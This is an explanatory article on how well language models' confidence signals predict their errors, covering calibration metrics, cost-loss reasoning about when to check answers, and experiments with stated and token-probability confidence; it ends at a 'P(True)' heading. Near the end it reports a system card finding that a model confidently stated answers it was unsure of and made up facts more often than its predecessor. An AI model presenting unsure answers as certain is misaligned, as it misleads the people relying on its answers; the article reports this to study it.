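# How well a language model's self-assessment predicts its errors, and how much that helps people decide when to trust an answer

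## What a confidence signal is and how to tell whether it is useful

A person who asks a question of a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, must decide whether to accept, check or discard the answer. Checking takes time, but accepting an answer unchecked is risky because a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of users, 38% of participants said that they always verify a model's output, 51% said that they check selectively, and 11% said that they never check.

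One participant in that study said they chose which answers to check by considering the stakes, how little they could judge from their own knowledge, and how illogical the answer seemed. A confidence signal offers another basis for that choice. It is any number, label or phrase meant to show how likely an answer is to be correct, such as "80%", "high confidence" or "I am fairly sure". If the signal comes from the model that gave the answer, it is a self-assessment. The model can write its confidence as a number or in words (stated confidence), or a developer can compute a signal from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, from how well repeated answers to the same question agree, or from the model's internal activations.

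The same metrics apply to all of these signals, however they are produced. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard metrics need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether it was correct. They also criticize developers for rarely publishing the results. In the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration and concede that they may have missed isolated cases. An accuracy score doesn't provide the same information. Two models that both answer 90% of questions correctly are very different to work with if one marks its errors as doubtful and the other presents every answer with equal confidence.

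### Three signals for the same 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. People encounter a similar error rate in practice. For The New York Times, the startup Oumi tested Google's AI-written search summaries on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a widely used accuracy benchmark. It found them accurate 91% of the time with Gemini 3, up from 85% with Gemini 2, according to the report carried by the Miami Herald. Google says the study has "serious holes", The Decoder reported.

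Now attach three different confidence signals to the same 1,000 answers.

| Signal | Confidence given | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| B | 97.5% | 800 | 780 | 20 |
| C | 90% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| C | 99.9% | 800 | 780 | 20 |

B and C sort the answers into the same two groups. Only the numbers on the groups differ.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

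P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

so that of 100 answers given 80%, 80 should be right. A and B both pass. C does not: its 90% answers are right 60% of the time, and its 99.9% answers are right 97.5% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the shortfall into one number. The analyst sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group k by its share of the N answers:

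ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

For C this is 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.90| + 0.8 × |0.975 − 0.999| = 0.079, and for A and B it is 0. The formula ignores direction, so an ECE of 0.079 can mean overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the group boundaries. If all the answers are in a single group, overconfidence on some cancels underconfidence on others. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version of the measure that doesn't need boundaries.

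Signal A poses a more serious problem because its ECE is a perfect 0, yet it doesn't help people decide which answers to check. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a degenerate case, in which a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can produce such a signal by printing that accuracy next to every answer.

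What A lacks is discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" (some papers write AUC). The name is forbidding but the idea is a bet, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half:

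AUROC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / all pairs

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. With 900 right and 100 wrong answers, there are 90,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under A, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Under B, the right answer has higher confidence in 780 × 80 = 62,400 pairs and lower confidence in 120 × 20 = 2,400. The remaining 25,200 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (62,400 + 12,600) / 90,000 = 0.83. C also has an AUROC of 0.83, because only the order of the confidence scores matters.

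Some papers leave the half credit for ties out of their printed formula. The one in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) counts only outright wins. Taken literally, it would give A a score of 0 and B 0.69. The paper puts chance at 0.5, so the software behind it presumably splits ties. When a signal has only a few possible values, the way ties are counted can change the score more than a real difference between two models would.

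The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination at once. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A scores (900 × 0.1² + 100 × 0.9²) / 1,000 = 0.09, B scores 0.0675, and C scores 0.086. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. For example, the 200 doubtful answers are right 60% of the time. Reporting 60% for them gives an average penalty of 0.24, while reporting 90% gives 0.33. No other number gives a lower average penalty than 60%, so exaggerating confidence can't improve the expected score.

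The score also splits into three parts, which *EpiCaR* (2026) calls calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and in the example it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the groups spreads around the overall 90%, and it is subtracted from the total. It is 0 for A and 0.0225 for both B and C. The calibration part measures miscalibration, which adds 0.0185 to C and nothing to A or B. When comparing models, a low Brier score may just mean that the questions were easy. For example, a constant 99% attached to a model that is right 99% of the time scores 0.0099, far better than B, although it is as useless as A for picking out errors.

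### What recalibration can repair

The numbers in Signal C are wrong in a way that is easy to fix. Take a batch of answers whose correctness is known, look at how often the answers at each confidence level were right, and replace the level with that rate. C's 90% becomes 60% and its 99.9% becomes 97.5%, and C has turned into B. This is recalibration. Guo and colleagues describe several standard ways to do it:

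- Histogram binning is the procedure just described, applied group by group.
- Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase to the data and chooses the position of the steps as well as their height.
- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, σ(az + b), to the model's raw score z, with only the two parameters a and b to estimate.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that temperature scaling, a one-parameter variant of Platt scaling, was often the most effective calibration method in tests on image and document classifiers from 2017.

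These remapping methods leave Signal A unchanged because its only level is 90%, and the answers at that level were right 90% of the time. More generally, AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so any rescaling that keeps the order does not change AUROC.

Real signals can look very much like C, though the error may run the other way. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and kept 99 of them. In a second step they asked one of the models, DeepSeek Flash, for the probability that its answer was true. This signal ranked the answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.920. But it averaged 77.6% on answers that were right 90.9% of the time, and its ECE was 0.133. Its Brier score of 0.132 is actually worse than the 0.083 that a constant 90.9% would have earned on the same questions.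 A reader who looked only at the Brier score would throw the signal away, when recalibration might well make a good one of it. ("Might", because only nine of the 99 answers were wrong, and nine errors cannot settle much.)

For this reason, AUROC seems at least as important as calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call it less interpretable and less useful for deployment, because a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same AUROC. That is true, and inflated confidences can harm people who believe them, as shown below. But someone with a set of answers already marked right or wrong can use them to correct the inflation, whereas they can't use them to fix a signal that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

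Recalibration requires a stock of marked answers, however. Guo and colleagues assume that these answers come from the same distribution as the answers the signal will later be used on, and a new topic or a new version of the model can break that assumption. The stock must also contain enough errors to give a reliable estimate. In a batch of 100 answers from the example, about 80 would fall in B's upper group and about two of those would be wrong, so the estimate of 97.5% could easily come out as 95% or 99%. The marking has to be accurate too, because a correct answer marked wrong makes the model look overconfident. When Meyer and colleagues checked by hand the answers that automatic scoring had counted as errors, DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9%.

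### When a check is worth its cost

To find out what a signal is worth, one has to put prices on the choices. Let c be the cost of checking an answer and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Assume for now that a check always finds the error and corrects it. Checking then costs c whatever the answer turns out to be, and accepting costs (1 − p) × L on average. So the user should check when

(1 − p) × L > c

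or, put differently, when the chance of an error exceeds c/L.

The rule comes from weather forecasting, where it can be used to decide whether to grit a road. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this cost-loss model to the early twentieth century and shows that each user of a forecast should act when the probability of the bad event exceeds their own ratio of the cost of acting to the loss it would prevent. This holds only if the forecast is calibrated. *GenCast* (2023) uses the same rule, with the same condition, to evaluate forecasts from a machine-learning weather model.

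If c = 1 and we start with L = 5, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20%. Signal A gives every answer a 10% chance of error, so the user checks nothing and accepts 100 wrong answers, for a total loss of 500. With Signal B, the user checks the 200 answers marked 60%, for a loss of 200, and accepts the other 800. Of those, 20 are wrong, which adds 100 and brings the total loss to 300.

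At L = 20, a user with Signal A checks all 1,000 answers, for a total of 1,000. A user with Signal B checks only the 200 doubtful answers and misses 20 errors among the rest, for a total of 200 + 20 × 20 = 600. At L = 50, leaving an answer with a 2.5% chance of error unchecked adds 1.25 on average, more than the 1 added by a check. The user with B therefore also checks all 1,000 answers, and both totals are 1,000. B is as well calibrated and discriminating as it was at L = 5, but it is no longer useful because a signal has value only where it changes what the user does.

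| Signal | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Cost at L = 5 | Cost at L = 20 | Cost at L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 0 | 0.83 | 0.0675 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
| C, taken at face value | 0.079 | 0.83 | 0.086 | 500 | 600 | 1,200 |

The row for C shows how miscalibration affects a user who believes the numbers. At L = 5, an answer marked 90% seems to carry an expected loss of only 0.5, so the user checks nothing and loses 500, the same as with no signal. C's numbers imply a total of only 104. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of weather-dependent decisions, measures this gap between the costs a user anticipates and the costs they incur separately. At L = 20, the same false numbers do no harm because they happen to fall on the correct side of the threshold. At L = 50, the user would do better to ignore the signal and check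 everything, for a total of 1,000. Believing the signal means accepting 800 answers marked 99.9%, and the 20 errors among them add 1,000 in losses, which brings the total to 1,200.

B saves money only when L is between 2.5 and 40. Below that range it is best to check nothing, and above it to check everything. B saves the most at L = 10, where it cuts the cost from 1,000 to 400. Knowing exactly which answers are wrong would cut it to 100. Richardson shows that for yes-or-no forecasts in general, the value, as a share of what perfect information would save, is greatest for the user whose c/L equals the base rate of the event, here 10%. Information is worth most to that user because checking everything and checking nothing have the same expected cost.

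Hardly anyone knows what stakes real users of AI answers face. In the weather studies that Richardson collects, the ratio of cost to loss is mostly low: 0.01 to 0.12 for fuelling aircraft, 0.03 for drying raisins, and 0.125 for gritting roads. If the cost of checking an AI answer is similarly small relative to the harm from a wrong one, many users are near or beyond the upper end of B's useful range, and they need a group of answers accurate enough to accept unchecked. AUROC does not show whether a signal provides such a group. For example, a fourth signal, D, assigns 75% confidence to all 100 wrong answers and 300 right ones, and 100% to the other 600 answers, all of which are right. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.83, the same as B's. With D, the user checks 400 answers at all three stakes, for a total cost of 400, which is worse than B at L = 5 and much better at L = 50.

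The Brier score ranks D below B, at 0.075. Richardson explains that this is because a forecast's improvement in Brier score over the base rate equals its overall value to users whose ratios of cost to loss are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Six in ten of those users have a ratio above 0.4 and gain nothing from either signal. Three in ten have a ratio between 0.1 and 0.4 (L between 2.5 and 10) and do better with B. Only the remaining tenth, who would lose more than ten times the cost of a check, do better with D. A hospital pharmacist is presumably in this last group.

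The third option is to discard an answer unchecked. If throwing away a correct answer forfeits a value D′, discarding loses p × D′ on average, and the user picks whichever of the three options has the lowest average loss. For B's doubtful group, discarding is better than checking if D′ is below about 1.67, as it might be when asking again takes almost no effort. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) analyse a system that can accept a model's response, reject it, or request a reliable verification. They prove that with a calibrated score the best policy needs only two thresholds. The system rejects responses that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one, and verifies those in between. They use "sharpness" for the property that makes a calibrated score useful, which is how often it comes close to 0 or 1 and so spares the user a check.

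### Three links between a signal and a better decision

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. For an AI answer, getting from quality to value takes three steps, and each can fail even when the others succeed.

To be useful, a confidence signal must track correctness. ECE, AUROC and the Brier score measure how well it does this, but they don't account for what the user already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of AI information to a person as the loss it could prevent beyond what that person's own knowledge already prevents. If a user would have spotted the same 200 doubtful answers without Signal B, the signal adds nothing for them,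 however high its AUROC.

The user must also read the signal correctly. In the model of Amin and colleagues, information can never harm a person who uses it optimally, because that person could always ignore it. They subtract a "behavioral penalty" when people use it less well. The believer in C at L = 50 incurs this penalty. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the losses into those from following the AI too often or too rarely and those from failing to tell good recommendations from bad. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues give reason to worry about how well users judge answers. Participants who saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini separated right from wrong less well than the models' own internal confidence did.

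Finally, the user must be able to act on the signal. High stakes can rule this out, as at L = 50, and so can a poor check. If a check finds and corrects only a share r of errors, the rule becomes r × (1 − p) × L > c. With r = 0.5 and L = 5, Signal B loses its advantage, because checking the 200 doubtful answers costs 200 and saves the same amount by preventing 40 errors worth 5 each. Checks of this quality may be common. The Decoder reports that in Oumi's test of Google's search summaries, 56% of the correct answers with Gemini 3 could not be verified from the linked sources, up from 37% with Gemini 2. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a paper on AI agents, concludes that researchers have to evaluate detection and action together. A system must both detect an error and find a replacement that resolves it at an acceptable cost, so a test should count the errors repaired, the right answers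 spoiled, and the computation used for both steps.

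## Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to get a confidence signal from a model is to ask for one. A user can type "how sure are you?" after any answer, and a developer can write a prompt that requests a percentage every time. The review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) calls this the explicit method, in contrast to implicit methods, in which an outside observer infers the model's uncertainty. Asking requires only text access to the model, so it also works for closed models, whose developers don't share the internal probabilities and activations.

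### What the number depends on

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so it matters whether the model gives its confidence score before or after its answer. A model that answers first can draw on the question, its answer and any written reasoning when it produces the score. If the score has to come first, the model is predicting whether an answer it hasn't written yet will be correct.

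Meyer and colleagues, whose trivia test appeared in the previous section, had each model return a short answer and a confidence in a single structured reply. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had the model reason step by step first in most of their tests. On multiple-choice questions, they had it give a probability for every option, and they rescaled the probabilities when these did not add up to 1.

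Alternatively, the developer can send the question and the finished answer back to the model in a second query and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. The model sees only what the developer includes in this query, so the developer decides whether to include the original reasoning and whether to present the answer as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's text. Some researchers use the probability that the model assigns to the word "true" instead of asking for a written number. This signal is known as P(True), and using it requires access to the model's probabilities. Meyer and colleagues use the same name for a number that the model writes out, so P(True) may refer to different measurements in different papers.

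Models can also express confidence as a phrase. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, let models choose from seven levels between "very low" and "very high". To compute calibration, they had to convert the phrases to numbers. They spaced them evenly, so "somewhat high" counts as 67%, although no model stated that figure. A different spacing would change the ECE for the same replies, but not the AUROC.

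A hedge in ordinary prose ("I believe it was 1912") is harder to score than a number, because someone has to decide how much doubt it expresses, if any. Yet most users get this form because they never ask for a number. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article by Bittel, the researcher Danny Oppenheimer says that people learn from birth to read cues such as a furrowed brow or a slow reply, and that chatbots offer few of them.

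### Why the numbers cluster on a few high values

When asked for their confidence as a percentage, models tend to use only a few values near the top of the range. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, a test with 237 exam questions, GPT-4o gave 98% of its answers a confidence score of 8 or more, presumably out of 10. Gemini 2.0 Pro did so for 99% and DeepSeek V3 for 98%. Wrong answers got similarly high scores. GPT-4o gave 8 or more to 67 of its 71 wrong answers, Gemini to 30 of 32, and DeepSeek to 33 of 35.

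Oppenheimer told Bittel that researchers still don't know exactly how these systems estimate their confidence, so any explanation of the clustering is partly guesswork. A model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its reply, so it may be imitating people, who tend to choose round, high figures when they write down how sure they are. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention imitation of human habits as a possible cause of overconfidence. Training that rewards confident-sounding answers may also contribute. Some of the clustering is justified, since a model that is right nine times in ten should give mostly high numbers.

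Round confidence figures do little harm by themselves. Michael and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave round figures 99% of the time on their LifeEval question set and still had an ECE of only 0.063. Confidence that barely changes as questions get harder is a bigger problem. LifeEval shows this unusually well because the difficulty of each of its 808 questions is known. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables supply the true probability for every guess.

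On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the 11 models gave an average confidence of 34.2% to guesses that had a 9.6% chance of being right. Overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. For every 10-point drop in the best attainable score, it rose by about 7 points in the six models that the researchers class as chat models, and by less than 2 points in the five that their makers market as reasoning models. It rose by 10 points in Claude Haiku 3, which means that the model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

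Noise alone may explain this hard-easy effect, which psychologists have known about in people since the 1970s. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, a hard test lowers accuracy more than confidence, which produces overconfidence, and an easy test does the reverse. Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across their six question sets, but whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the test. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law-school admission exam, where they got 58.6% right, and all but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but calibration figures for newer models also describe performance on a particular set of questions.

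### Estimates before and after a task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case of the hard end. After five practice sketches with feedback, people and chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted, this time without feedback. They estimated their scores both before and after those 20 sketches.

| Sketches out of 20 | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
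|---|---|---|---|
| People (164) | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 (30 runs) | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (30 runs) | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

Gemini predicted that it would get ten of 20 sketches right, even though it had presumably done badly during practice. It got fewer than one in 20 right, but afterward it raised its estimate to more than 14.

In some of the study's experiments, models also adjusted their expectations after the task, although the university's summary said that only the humans could. The summary is right about the sketches. But in a 22-question trivia test run in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.5's estimate of its own score was off by an average of 2.15 questions before the test and 1.44 after it. Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates also improved, while the people's did not. In the next trivia test, the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7's estimates were slightly worse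 after the task. Whether estimates improve seems to depend on the model and the task, and all of these models are old by now.

Even Gemini's confidence in its individual guesses had some value. Its AUROC was 0.74, because it tended to give higher confidence to the few correct guesses. Only about 28 of the 600 guesses were correct, so Cash and colleagues advise scepticism, and their 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.85. Elsewhere, confidence was mostly poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.65 on the two trivia tests, which Cash and colleagues designed so that nobody could easily look up the answers. People did no better, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.52.

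### Three ways to score the same trivia answers

On ordinary trivia, newer models rank their answers much better. In September 2026 Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia collection. They compared the confidence each model stated with its answer, the confidence it stated in a second query, and the share of three additional answers that agreed with the first.

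| Model | Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | With the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Second query | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | With the answer | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Second query | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement | 0.790 | 0.144 | 0.148 |

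The stated number needed the fewest calls, and for both models its Brier score was better than that of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy. Agreement came last in both rankings, although it takes three extra calls. On four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Averaging agreement with the stated number raised the AUROC for DeepSeek and lowered it for Sonnet, but both changes were well within the range of chance.

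We can't tell from this test whether a second query is better than a number given with the answer. The second query did slightly better for Sonnet and slightly worse for the other model. Sonnet's 8 errors and 91 right answers make 728 pairs, so its lead of 0.022 for the second query amounts to 16 pairs. Moving a single wrong answer past 16 right ones in the confidence ranking would be enough to erase that lead.

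It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to longer text. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. The researchers could check 88 of the claims against Wikipedia. The 83 true ones had an average confidence of 92%, and the five false ones averaged 83%. The confidences separated true claims from false ones fairly well (the AUROC was 0.88), but those on the false claims were still high enough to reassure a reader.

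Faulty reference answers distort all such figures by making a model look overconfident. The automatic scorer rejected any answer that didn't match TriviaQA's list of accepted answers, and it counted 14 errors for DeepSeek and 12 for Sonnet. Meyer and colleagues checked these by hand and found that four of the 14 and three of the 12 were right. One reference answer listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so the scorer rejected the correct answer, eight. Meyer and colleagues also dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. They checked only the answers that the scorer had rejected, so any wrong answer it had accepted still counts as right.

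### Small changes to the question

Rewording the request would not change a model's stated confidence if that confidence measured something fixed. Meyer and colleagues kept the 99 remaining answers and repeated the second query in two other forms. They asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and separately for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one.

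The rewordings changed the scores by 4 to 8 points on average. Depending on the model and the wording, they moved between four and nine of the 99 answers across the 80% mark, which would change what a user checks if they check every answer below it. That is a lot when the models made only eight or nine errors in total. The ranking of the answers changed too. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one rewording and to 0.909 with the other, while the first rewording raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944. Some of Sonnet's change may be random, because its provider doesn't let users turn off the randomness in its replies. DeepSeek ran without that randomness, and its results changed just as much.

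Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In June 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, and asked models for their confidence in each of the four options. In one version the option appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other it was part of the user's message. Across six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), average confidence was higher in the "own" version by 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for the seven phrases. This is the opposite of what models' reputation for agreeing with their users would suggest. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

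The averages don't show how much the models differed. For written percentages, the gap was 35 points in Qwen3 30B and under 2 in Llama 3.1 70B. Besides the author, the wording of the two prompts also differed. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which could account for part of the effect.

The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This takes no extra work and lowered ECE in every comparison. But three of the four options on each MMLU question are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence across the board will improve calibration there. The gap persisted on maths problems and open-ended questions, which makes the advice more convincing. Where a model is usually right and already underconfident, as DeepSeek Flash was in the second query, the same change could make calibration worse. And because the study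 reports ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC, we can't tell whether the change helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Figures for current frontier models

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) is the most recent comparison of leading models. Three people, aged 17, 28 and 45, answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Six models then had to match each text to its author's age and sex and state their confidence in each match. The texts go against stereotype, because the teenager wrote the most formal one and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

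| Model | Matches correct | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

The first two columns of figures come from the version of the task without background information, and the correlations pool four versions. A correlation of 0 means confidence had no linear relation to being right, and a negative correlation means the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 has a clearly positive correlation, and it is tiny.

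Lee concludes that stated confidence is more useful for identifying which model gave an answer than for identifying which answers are wrong. Each model's confidence stayed within its own narrow range, with a standard deviation of 5 to 13 points. Models with higher confidence weren't reliably more accurate, either. Gemini and DeepSeek both reported confidence in the high eighties, but Gemini got three-quarters of the matches right, while DeepSeek did worse than would be expected from guessing.

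These correlations shouldn't be read as general properties of the models, because the 1,075 usable sessions covered only three texts. A model that happens to report its highest confidence on the one text it gets wrong will show a negative correlation, even if its confidence predicts its errors well on other questions. The three matches in a session also depend on each other, which makes the weaker correlations (Claude's and Gemini's) less certain than they look.

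The format mattered here as well. When Lee asked for a probability for each of the three labels instead of a single confidence, GPT-4o's answers were about as spread out as a split of 62, 19 and 19%, which shows far more doubt than its usual confidence of 86%. The change did not make the model much better at the task, and its top choice was right 34% of the time.

On this task, GPT-4o's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 60 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model about two years newer, the gap was 1 point. Much of the improvement came from better accuracy, which rose by 38 points while confidence fell by 22. The correlation between confidence and correctness went from clearly negative to roughly zero, so ranking answers by confidence is no longer misleading, but it still doesn't help identify mistakes. The newer model is therefore close to Signal A in the earlier example, since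 its confidence is almost exactly right only on average.

Outside researchers produced the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 and the models in Lee's study. Developers have published less. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. It also reports that Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. This shows that a model can become more accurate while becoming less honest about its doubts. But the summary gives no number for either finding, so nobody can use it to compare models or correct for the problem.

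Very hard questions would make a good test because the hard-easy effect predicts that overconfidence is worst on them. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which introduced a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reported low accuracy and poor calibration in the leading models of the time. Accuracy has since risen, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page now lists Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. Those scores don't show whether calibration has also improved. A model that answered 55% of the questions correctly but stated 90% confidence in every answer would still be overconfident by 35 points.

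### Whether stated confidence is good enough to use

It is worth asking a model to state its confidence with its answer, because this adds only a few tokens and needs no extra call or access to the model's internals. More often than not, the stated confidence also helps predict whether the answer is right. Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy across their question sets, and the two models in the TriviaQA test were very good at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Lee's negative correlations suggest that models can make confident mistakes on misleading material, but they come from only three texts and carry less weight than results from thousands of ordinary questions.

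A model's stated confidence is hard to take at face value because it changes with the difficulty of the questions, the wording of the request and who appears to have written the answer. A developer can correct for some of this by keeping the prompt fixed and recalibrating the numbers, but anyone who later rewords the request, or asks for the confidence in a second query instead of the first reply, has to recalibrate again.

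A person in a chat window can't do any of that. Trent Cash, the lead author of the sketch study, suggests in Bittel's article that people ask for confidence on important questions and treat a low figure as a good sign that the answer is unreliable. The nursing exam results partly support this advice. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 together gave 711 answers, 138 of them wrong. Only 13 answers had a confidence below 8, but eight of those were wrong, three times the average error rate, so a low score from these models was a good reason to check. The other 130 wrong answers had a confidence of 8 or higher, so a high score was little reason to skip checking.

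## Reading confidence from probabilities, repeated answers and internal states

A developer can get a confidence signal without asking the model to state one. One source is the probability that the model computes for every possible next token each time it writes one. Another is how well the model's answers agree when it answers the same question several times. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also read its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, calls a method black-box if it uses only the model's replies and grey-box if it also uses the probabilities. Methods that read activations need more access than either.

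### The probability of the chosen option

A model gives each possible next token i a raw score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. It is 1 by default, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the tokens.

For a multiple-choice question, the developer puts a letter in front of each option, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads off the probability of each letter. The most probable letter is the model's answer, and its probability is the confidence signal. This takes no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities to answer the question, but the provider must be willing to share them.

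Much of the research on these signals goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved when the prompt contained five solved examples and got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

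Lettered options also avoid the typical problem with token probabilities in free text, where the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president." An answer can therefore have a low probability just because there are many ways to phrase it.

Further training can also distort the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward replies that people prefer. Its calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three sets of questions. Later models have needed stronger corrections. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures of 4.1 for GPT-4o, 4.9 for Qwen 80B, 5.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 29.3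 for a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters. With two options, a temperature of 4.1 turns a probability of 99% into 75%, and 29.3 turns it into 54%, so DeepSeek's raw probabilities greatly overstated how likely its answers were to be right.

This temperature correction is guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged only when each question has two options, though Kumaran and colleagues treat AUROC as unaffected. With four options, a higher temperature lowers the top probability more when the other three are all somewhat plausible than when only one other option is close, so the ranking of questions by confidence can change.

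All of this assumes that the model answers immediately. A reasoning model first writes out a long chain of thought, which usually includes an answer by the end. The probability of the final letter may then be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### P(True)

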